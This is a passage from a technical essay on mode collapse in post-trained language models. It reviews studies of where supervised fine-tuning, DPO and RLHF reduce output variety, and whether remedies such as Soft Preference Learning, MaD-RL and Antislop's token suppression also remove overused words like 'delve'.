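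Janus's experiments with temperature also count against uniform sharpening. If training had multiplied all the log-odds by one factor, sampling at a temperature equal to that factor would restore the base model. At T = 1.4 the tuned model's answers hardly changed. At T = 1.9 they followed the favoured phrases at first but soon degenerated into nonsense. With a uniform factor of 1.9 or more, the text at T = 1.9 would have been at least as coherent as the base model's, and with a smaller factor, the favoured phrases would have been no more likely than in the base model. Training must therefore have increased some log-odds by a much larger factor than others, at least in this model and on the few prompts that Janus tried.

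*Mysteries of mode collapse* originally attributed mode collapse to RLHF, including in its title. Janus later learned that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF and added a correction. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a March 2023 reply from Conjecture, explained that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples.

The reply measured the entropy of the distribution over the numbers for code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002, and the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. Entropy is zero when a model always gives the same number and about 6.7 bits when all 101 numbers are equally likely. The RLHF model did not collapse to 97, and across four prompts the base model, code-davinci-002, did not have consistently higher entropy than the tuned models. The reply suggests that the KL penalty in RLHF, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, preserves entropy.

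Four prompts are a small sample, and two of them imitated command-line sessions. Janus had already found that text-davinci-002 spread its choices relatively evenly across numbers when it imitated a Python interpreter, so those two prompts were unlikely to reveal a difference. OpenAI's interface hid the probabilities of the less likely numbers, so the entropies are uncertain. The argument about the KL penalty holds only if β is large enough. According to the reply itself, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed lower entropy after RLHF on some tasks.

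A commenter on the reply objected that next-token entropy can miss sameness in whole texts. Christiano had told Janus about a model that OpenAI accidentally trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever story it began, it ended up describing a wedding party. Such a model may have many options for each word and still always end with the same scene. The commenter had seen something similar in poetry, where text-davinci-003 produced only sentimental verse while text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and forms.

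Next-token entropy is roughly the right measure for synonyms, because the choice between "delve into" and "explore" happens at a single token. But the reply applied this measure only to numbers.

A model can also look varied within one answer and still have fixed preferences. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had tuned models write sequences of random numbers. The overall frequencies became much more even, but the models rarely repeated a number. A fair generator drawing ten numbers from 0 to 10 would repeat at least one more than 99% of the time. Similarly, a model could use "underscore" on nearly every page without using it twice on the same page.

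### Which stage narrows the output?

If tuning on rated examples can narrow a model's output without RLHF, preference optimization may not be the main cause. Several studies that compared models before and after each training stage disagree about where most of the variety is lost.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, isolated the effect of the final stage of tuning. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it using PPO, with β = 0.05, against a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. Before and after PPO, the model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at T = 1. RLHF made the 16 summaries of a post much more alike in word sequence and meaning, but not noticeably more logically consistent with one another.

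A verbal habit, though, recurs across subjects. To measure variety across posts, Kirk and colleagues took one summary of each post and compared them. The RLHF model's summaries were only slightly less varied than the supervised model's. When they used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model, variety across posts did not fall, so the reward model's preferences alone can't explain the difference. They found no meaningful differences in variety when the models followed general instructions, perhaps because their measures suit short texts.

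When they raised β, the summaries of each post became less varied, although the theory of the KL penalty predicts the opposite. The training runs may have ended far from the ideal distribution, which would make the formula a poor guide to the loss of variety.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) also compared training stages, but measured variety in next-token predictions separately from variety in finished outputs. It found that supervised and reward-based training affected the two differently. Synonym choice is a matter of next-token variety, so a study of finished outputs may attribute a verbal habit to the wrong stage.

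In reasoning, most of the loss of variety seems to come from supervised fine-tuning. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* that this stage raised the share of problems a model solved on its first attempt but sharply reduced the share it solved at least once in several attempts. Later reinforcement learning did not reverse that reduction.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, attribute much of the disagreement to training data. They tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The Think line was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models. The Instruct line started from Think's supervised checkpoint and was trained on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, with the reasoning removed. Both lines then went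 through DPO and reinforcement learning. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which included summaries, code, mathematics and stories. The table shows the average change in variety of meaning after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
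|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety in supervised training, so DPO had little left to remove. Instruct kept more through supervised training, and DPO then removed much of it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the data affects when a model loses variety more than how much it loses in the end. But Instruct's supervised training started from a model that had already narrowed, so Think and Instruct differ in more than their data. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled every model at T = 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1. The table therefore shows losses relative to a base model that decoding had already sharpened.

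Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, which differ from one another. RL-Zero's models solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, while the final Think model solved 93%. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming benchmark, about 60% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following instructions. Removing errors can't directly explain a narrower choice between "delve into" and "explore", because both are correct.

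Unlike variety of meaning, variety of word sequences stayed level or increased on most tasks after tuning. On story prompts, the Think line's score for word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By these measures, the tuned model told more similar stories in more varied language. If training had narrowed all choices equally, the variety of wording should have fallen too.

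This result isn't evidence against verbal habits, for two reasons. At T = 0.6, the base model may have fallen into loops, as Llama's base version sometimes did, which would lower its score. Overusing one word also hardly affects the measure. If all 16 stories contained "underscore" once, that would be one repeated word among thousands, and most of the sequences containing it would still differ. A model can therefore have a varied vocabulary overall and still overuse a few words. The last stage of training did reduce the variety of word sequences on nearly all tasks, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning standardizes surface form.

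### Always solved or never solved

The clearest sign of sharpening outside word choice comes from tasks that require using tools over several steps. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 pairs of base and tuned models from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families. Each model made 128 attempts at every task in three benchmarks, including WebShop, a simulated online shop. The base models received a simple prompt and a more forgiving tool-calling interface because many did poorly without this help.

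For the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the results on WebShop were:

| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The tuned model was more reliable on a single attempt, but it solved 56% of the tasks at least once, compared with almost 88% for the base model. The base model was ahead with three or more attempts per task. On WebShop, the 4-billion-parameter base model still trailed its tuned version at 128 attempts, so the loss was greatest where the base model already had many ways to succeed.

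Sharpening would help on some tasks and hurt on others. Suppose a model can take 91 routes through a task, one with a probability of 10% and the others with 1% each. If the 10% route is the only correct one, a sharpening factor of 3 raises the success rate from 10% to 92%. If the 10% route is a mistake and only one of the 1% routes is correct, the same factor cuts the success rate from 1% to less than 0.1%. In that second case, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts falls from 72% to 11%.

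However, tilting could produce the same three categories if it gave the model a new preferred route. "Never solved" is a little too strong, since a model that solves a task 2% of the time can still fail it 128 times in a row.

Oh and colleagues measure the loss with what they call the sharpening tax. For each model, they average the number of failed attempts before the first success across tasks, counting zero for tasks the model solves immediately or never solves. The tax is the base model's average minus the tuned model's, so it is positive when repeated attempts help the tuned model less. A scaled version, which covers only tasks where the first attempt failed, was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the tax can be positive because the tuned model lost solutions or because it found them sooner. The WebShop table is therefore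 better evidence of lost solutions than these 36 positive results.

The developers of these models have not fully disclosed their training recipes, so the 14 pairs can't show which stage caused the loss. Oh and colleagues also trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning on two puzzle games. On Sokoban, PPO raised first-attempt success from 20.7% to 46.5% but cut the share of puzzles solved at least once in 128 attempts from 76.6% to 55.0%. On FrozenLake, first-attempt success rose from 26.3% to 63.7%, while the share solved within 128 attempts fell from 89.1% to 74.1%. Reinforcement learning can therefore cause this loss by itself, although RL-Zero kept most of its variety of meaning. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so they do not directly conflict.

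### One side by default

Variety of meaning also fell on prompts about contested values, by 78% in Karouzos and colleagues' Think line. It's unclear whether the training data in such cases favoured one opinion strongly or only slightly.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) chose which preference to train into each model. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, which represented opposite ends of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of each model toward each end, for 12 runs per model. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama with RLHF.

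Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. This happened even when the untrained model had leaned the other way, which sharpening can't explain. The new default also carried over to topics left out of training and, increasingly, to answers in the models' own words.

The finding most relevant to verbal habits is that training a model on some subjects gave it a consistent preference on others. But each pair of answers expressed opposite values, a difference that a model can recognize in any context. "Delve into" and "explore" have no comparable difference in meaning for a model to generalize from.

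The preference was also strong in most runs. The supervised examples always gave the trained side, and in the standard DPO and RLHF data the trained side won every comparison. In some RLHF runs, Dierking and colleagues reversed the preferred answer on 25% or 45% of the training questions. Reversing 45% leaves a majority of 55 to 45, close to the preference that Juzek and Ward measured among raters. At β = 0.1, the ideal model, starting from an even split, would turn that majority into an 88% share. Dierking and colleagues report that default answers collapsed across the training setups they evaluated, which included these noisier runs.

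Training also made the models worse at adopting the other side when a prompt told them to. They mostly failed on questions where they could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view. After a little further training on recognizing the two views, Llama went from near zero to over 90% on new questions, both at matching answers to views and at adopting the requested view. Its default answers mostly stayed on the trained side, so a default can persist even when the model is able to choose the alternative.

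The same effect occurs less deliberately in creative writing. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that tuned models' stories converge on similar emotional arcs and types of opening, even after training meant to preserve variety. Its preliminary explanation is that training amplifies preferences hidden in the comparisons.

### From answers to synonyms

The formula for the ideal tuned model applies to opinions, solutions and verbs alike, but the reward gaps can differ in size. Suppose 88% of raters prefer one stance to another, a gap of 2, while 52.4% prefer one verb to another, a gap of 0.096. Starting from an even split, training at β = 0.5 would make the model choose the preferred stance 98% of the time but the preferred verb only 55% of the time. The loss of variety in opinions and solutions is therefore weak evidence that training also amplifies very small preferences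 between words.

Narrower answers could still create verbal habits by giving certain words more places to appear. When Janus asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, it kept answering that there was no single answer. Even when Janus changed the wording partway through an answer and let the model continue, it usually ended by leaving the matter to the individual. The stock phrases recurred because the model kept taking the same noncommittal position. If a tuned model ends most essays with a balanced conclusion, it will write "nuanced" more often, even if its choice between "nuanced" and "subtle" never changes. This may partly explain the rise of "nuanced" in Llama.

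The Olmo 3 checkpoints would allow a direct test of whether word choice narrows by the same process as meaning. For each group of answers that make the same point, a researcher could measure the share that use the most common synonym. If the process is the same, that share should jump during supervised fine-tuning in the Think line and rise again during DPO in the Instruct line.

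## Do remedies against lost variety also remove the habits?

If training turns slight preferences into habits by concentrating probability, then training that prevents the concentration should make the favoured words rarer. Each method researchers have proposed for restoring variety could therefore test the amplification claim. However, the papers on the five training methods discussed here measure the variety of whole answers, solutions, molecules or languages, and do not count words such as "delve" before and after training. We therefore have to infer how each method would affect the choice between two near-synonyms.

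### What the methods aim for

The KL penalty in standard preference training does two jobs. It rewards the tuned model for spreading its probability widely (high entropy), and it rewards the model for writing text that the reference model finds likely. A single weight, β, controls both. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, introduced Soft Preference Learning, which gives the entropy part its own weight, α. The ideal log-odds between two words are then

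(β × reference log-odds + reward gap) / α.

When α equals β, this is the standard formula. Raising α above β divides the standard log-odds by α/β, which Slocum and colleagues call the global temperature. This ratio works like a decoding temperature above 1, but it flattens the distribution over whole answers instead of each token's distribution.

Slocum and colleagues argue that if a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, standard training will still make the model choose one of them nearly all the time. Their formula supports this only if β is very small or the preference is more than slight. At β = 0.1, starting from an even split, a vote of 80 to 20 leads the model to use the winning word 99.9999% of the time. A vote of 52.4 to 47.6 raises the winning word's share to 72%, and an exactly even vote changes nothing.

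Preference-matching RLHF, the method of Xiao and colleagues, replaces the KL penalty with an entropy term of weight 1 and drops the reference model, so the target is the raters' own split. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, adds a bonus to rare good answers so that all good answers are equally likely in the target. At β = 0.1, "explore" would need a bonus of 0.137 to become as likely as "delve into". Of this, 0.096 cancels the raters' preference and 0.041 cancels the reference model's 60/40 preference for "delve into".

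The table gives the share of "delve into" that each method aims for when raters prefer the phrase 52.4% of the time. In the last column, I assume that supervised fine-tuning has created a habit before preference training begins.

| Method | Reference model splits 60/40 | Reference model splits 95/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, β = 0.1 | 80% | 98% |
| Standard training, β = 1 | 62% | 95% |
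| Soft Preference Learning, β = 0.1, global temperature 2 | 66% | 88% |
| Soft Preference Learning, β = 0.1, α = 1 | 53% | 60% |
| Preference matching | 52% | 52% |
| MARA, if both phrases count as good | 50% | 50% |

With a 60/40 reference model, every alternative keeps "delve into" well below the 80% that standard training produces. With a 95/5 reference model, raising β leaves the habit in place, while preference matching and MARA remove it because their targets don't depend on how strongly the reference model favours the phrase. So if either of these two methods made a favourite word rarer, we would know that the model had concentrated its probability on that word, but not whether preference training or the supervised examples had caused this.

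Comparing runs that differ only in β would isolate the preference stage better. But real runs may not follow the formula, since Kirk and colleagues found that a higher β made summaries less varied.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* attributes the lost variety to supervised fine-tuning. It argues that fine-tuning data is much less varied than pretraining text, that the model shifts toward this narrower data, and that the problem gets worse as models grow. Its remedy is to pretrain the model on documents paired with descriptions of their meaning, then preserve the model's range of descriptions during later training. If a verbal habit comes from the supervised examples, changing the preference objective would not address its source.

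### Soft Preference Learning against a higher temperature

Raising the decoding temperature also weakens a habit. At T = 1.4, an 80/20 pair becomes 73/27. But the higher temperature also raises the probability of tokens that make no sense in the sentence. Suppose 10,000 such tokens share 0.1% of the probability at some position. At T = 1.4 they share about 8%, enough to ruin almost any paragraph.

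Slocum and colleagues tested whether their method, Soft Preference Learning, avoids this. They trained an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a public set of human comparisons, using ordinary DPO and Soft Preference Learning, both with β = 0.1. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of variety. In all nine combinations, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO at higher temperatures. In six, it also beat DPO combined with top-p, top-k or a similar cutoff. Its answers got worse as the global temperature rose but never became mostly nonsense.

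The measures of variety cover similarity of meaning, logical disagreement and differences in content, and an AI judge also assesses the organization and style of the text. None of these measures covers vocabulary. The paper says its method increases lexical variety, and the most relevant evidence is a set of 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The DPO model often gave the doctor the same name, and both of the paper's sample stories feature a "Dr. Amelia". At a global temperature of 2, the names varied more, with far fewer garbled words than DPO produced at T = 1.4.

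Choosing a character's name is a good proxy for choosing among near-synonyms, because almost any name would fit and raters have little reason to prefer one. The most common name appeared less often when training concentrated probability less. But raising the sampling temperature had the same effect on the names, so the experiment mainly confirms that flattening a lopsided distribution makes its most likely option rarer. It doesn't show how that name became the most common.

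The gain in variety also reduced accuracy on some problems. On hard school mathematics problems, DPO solved 48.8% within 128 attempts, DPO at T = 1.1 solved 54.1%, and Soft Preference Learning at a global temperature of 1.1 solved 58.3%. On problems of medium difficulty, DPO did better, solving 85.3% against 81.1% for Soft Preference Learning. Weakening the model's favourite approach lowers accuracy when that approach is usually right. Favouring certain verbs has no such advantage, but these methods cannot weaken that preference without also changing how the model does mathematics.

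### Matching the raters without gaining variety

The plain version of preference matching failed to produce natural text. Xiao and colleagues measured a perplexity of 2,344 for the small OPT model after this training, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. They suspect the cause is the huge number of possible answers, most of which are gibberish that the reward model never learned to score. Without a reference model, the entropy term spreads probability over all of these answers.

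Their working version applies the entropy term only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and uses the ordinary KL penalty for the rest. It came 29% to 41% closer than standard RLHF to the reward model's preferences.

It did not make the output more varied. In the Llama experiments, its answers had lower entropy than those from standard RLHF in all nine settings. In the setting that matched the raters best, at β = 1, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while the average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254. A model can therefore match the raters' split between pairs of answers more closely and still write more predictable text. These results give no evidence that its favourite words became rarer.

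### Counting what the model produces

Two other methods count the model's own outputs during training. One is inverse probability scaling, which *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes as a remedy for the rich-get-richer effect. It divides each answer's reward by how often its outcome occurs in the group of sampled answers. With this change, the optimal model produces each outcome with a probability proportional to its reward.

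It worked well on problems with a known list of valid solutions. On three reasoning puzzles, the share of valid solutions found rose from 16% with ordinary GRPO to 44%, from 32% to 90%, and from 10% to 61%. In a search for drug-like molecules, the number of distinct candidates above a strict quality threshold rose from 418 to 1,580.

The method has no effect on ordinary prose if it counts whole answers. No two long answers are identical, so in a group of 16 each has a frequency of 1/16. Dividing by that frequency multiplies every reward by 16, and GRPO cancels the change when it rescales rewards within the group. A developer would have to count words instead. The method also may not preserve variety in anything it doesn't count. In the paper's grid experiment, the agent kept visiting both goals, which the method counted, but settled on a few of the many routes to each, which it did not count.

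The other problem is that human comparisons determine only the gap between two scores, not the zero point of the reward. If "explore" scores 1 and "delve into" scores 1.096, the method's target share for "delve into" is 52%. If the scores are 0 and 0.096, the gap is the same but the target is 100%.

*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Meta that lets the developer choose the distribution of answers. It sorts each sampled answer into a category, counts the categories in the group, and adds reward for those that fall short of the target. Suppose the target is 60% "delve into" and 40% "explore", but "delve into" appears in 13 of 16 answers. In the simplest version, each answer's extra reward is the target share minus the actual share, or −0.21 for "delve into" and +0.21 for "explore". A version based on the forward KL gives −0.26 and +1.13, a much larger reward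 for the rarer word.

MaD-RL was tested on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with five natural languages for mathematics and five programming languages for code. Supervised training first made the languages in each set roughly equally common. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers then moved the model mostly to Chinese on one mathematics benchmark, to Spanish on another, and back to Python for code. When MaD-RL was given an even split as its target, every run stayed closer to that split than the most even of the correctness-only runs, but median accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 points lower than with correctness-only training.

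The drift to a single language resembles the growth of a verbal habit, since nobody rewarded Spanish itself. But the model's accuracy differs between languages, so unequal rewards can explain the drift without a rich-get-richer effect. A sentence slot that two verbs fill equally well would make a cleaner experiment, and researchers could run it using MaD-RL with the verbs as categories.

Kulkarni and colleagues point out that when every answer in a group belongs to the same category, the corrections cancel out and nothing brings the missing category back. Some of their runs reduced a wanted category to less than 2% of answers. This limit matters for words because a word that people use once in thousands of sentences would be missing from nearly every group. Counts pooled over many prompts, which they describe as an option, suit words better, because a verbal habit depends on how often a word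 appears overall.

### Stories that stay alike

A method can preserve variety on one measure but not on another. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, argues that researchers have judged these remedies by surface measures such as varied wording, which miss the similar emotional arcs and openings it still found in stories after the remedies. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier work on variety for measuring repeated words and distances between texts without specifying which features of a story are worth preserving.

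A remedy could likewise raise a model's variety scores and leave its overuse of "underscore" untouched.

The formula for Soft Preference Learning suggests why some patterns would survive such training. Starting from an even split, with β = 0.1 and a global temperature of 2, the training target gives a word that wins 52.4% of comparisons 62% of its slots. A type of opening that wins 88% of comparisons still gets more than 99.9%. A mild remedy should therefore remove habits that rest on slight preferences and leave those that rest on strong ones. This would be a useful test of the amplification claim, because if the claim is right, "delve" and similar words should be among the first to fade. The workshop paper's preliminary diagnosis doesn't include the strength of the amplified preferences.

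### Removing the preference from the data

Mahapatra's pretraining experiment with an entropy bonus comes closest to a word count after one of these remedies, but his models had no preference training.

OpenAI tried to remove the model's preference for "goblin" by removing the reward that encouraged it. Before doing so, it had found that mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the "Nerdy" prompt, although only answers with the prompt earned the reward. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI gives no figure for a model trained afterwards, so we don't know whether removing the reward was enough.

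None of the papers covered here balances synonyms in the preference data, though the experiment would be simple. A researcher could swap "delve into" and "explore" at random in both answers of every pair, so that neither word is more common in the preferred answers, then retrain the model and count how often it uses each. If the habit came from the raters' liking for the word, or from its association with better answers, the tuned model should use the two words in the same ratio as the reference model. If it still favored "delve into" more than the reference model does, the cause would have to be the training dynamics or spillover from other words. A habit that came from the supervised examples would already be present in the reference model.

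### Suppressing the words directly

Some remedies target a list of overused words, whatever the reason for their overuse. The most thorough set is in *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares the frequency of words and phrases in 2,000 stories from each model with their frequency in human writing. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do, and "shimmered" about 2,900 times as often. Such ratios are unstable because people hardly ever write "Elara", but the model clearly overuses both words.

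The lists of overused patterns were similar within a model family and differed between families. This fits the accidental-lead explanation better than the Korean study's finding of shared favourites did, because accidental leads should vary with each company's data and raters. Three families are too few to settle the question.

Their first tool works during decoding. When a listed phrase appears, the software goes back to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of its first token, and samples again. The penalty is adjustable, and at a strength of 0.4 it divides the probability by 10,000 before rescaling, which would cut a word's chance from 95% to about 0.2%. The word still gets through if nothing else fits, as "tapestry" would in an essay on tapestries. At full strength, the tool removed all of the roughly 8,000 listed patterns without lowering writing quality as judged by GPT-5,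 but it slowed generation by 69% to 96%. Banning tokens outright can block unrelated words, since a ban on "catatonic" can block every word that begins with the token "cat". With 8,000 patterns banned this way, the quality score fell to 28 out of 100.

The second tool trains the suppression into the model. Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) takes the position where a listed phrase began and raises several acceptable alternatives above the phrase's first token. It stops pushing once an alternative leads by a set margin, and it holds the scores of all other tokens close to their old values. The researchers compared it with DPO on the same pairs:

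| Training of Gemma 3 12B | Listed patterns removed | Vocabulary variety (untrained = 100) | Writing quality (untrained = 67.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 101 | 68.9 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 95 | 67.5 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 91 | 63.0 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 74 | 54.6 |

FTPO removed nine tenths of the listed habits with almost no change in vocabulary variety, while DPO removed four fifths and variety fell by as much as a quarter. Overall variety is therefore a poor guide to verbal habits, which makes it harder to infer the overuse of words such as "delve" from the variety scores of the five training methods.

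We learn almost nothing about a habit's cause from suppressing it, because a large enough push against a word will remove it however it gained its lead. The size of the push is more informative. In one FTPO run that removed 84.5% of the listed patterns, the scores of the unwanted tokens fell by 3.9 on average and those of the alternatives rose by 1.2, a shift of about 5.2 in log-odds. Training stops pushing once the alternative leads by 2. If most pairs ended near that point, the overused words had originally led each alternative by about 3, or roughly 20 to 1. By comparison, a 52.4% preference adds only about 1 to the log-odds at β = 0.1. The estimate is rough, and it covers only places where the model had chosen the word, where its lead was likely largest.

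The DPO runs also match the prediction that DPO has no finite target when one option loses every comparison. Paech and colleagues saw the scores of wanted and unwanted tokens drift apart for as long as training continued. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 limited the damage but reduced suppression by 15.9%. A consistent preference about a single token can evidently change a model a great deal, though raters' preferences about "delve" were far from unanimous.

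A word list also leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining words unchanged. If a model chooses "delve into" 80% of the time in a given position, "explore" 16% and "examine" 4%, a complete ban on "delve into" raises "explore" to 80%. The suppression scores count only the listed patterns, so they would miss a new favourite that emerged this way.
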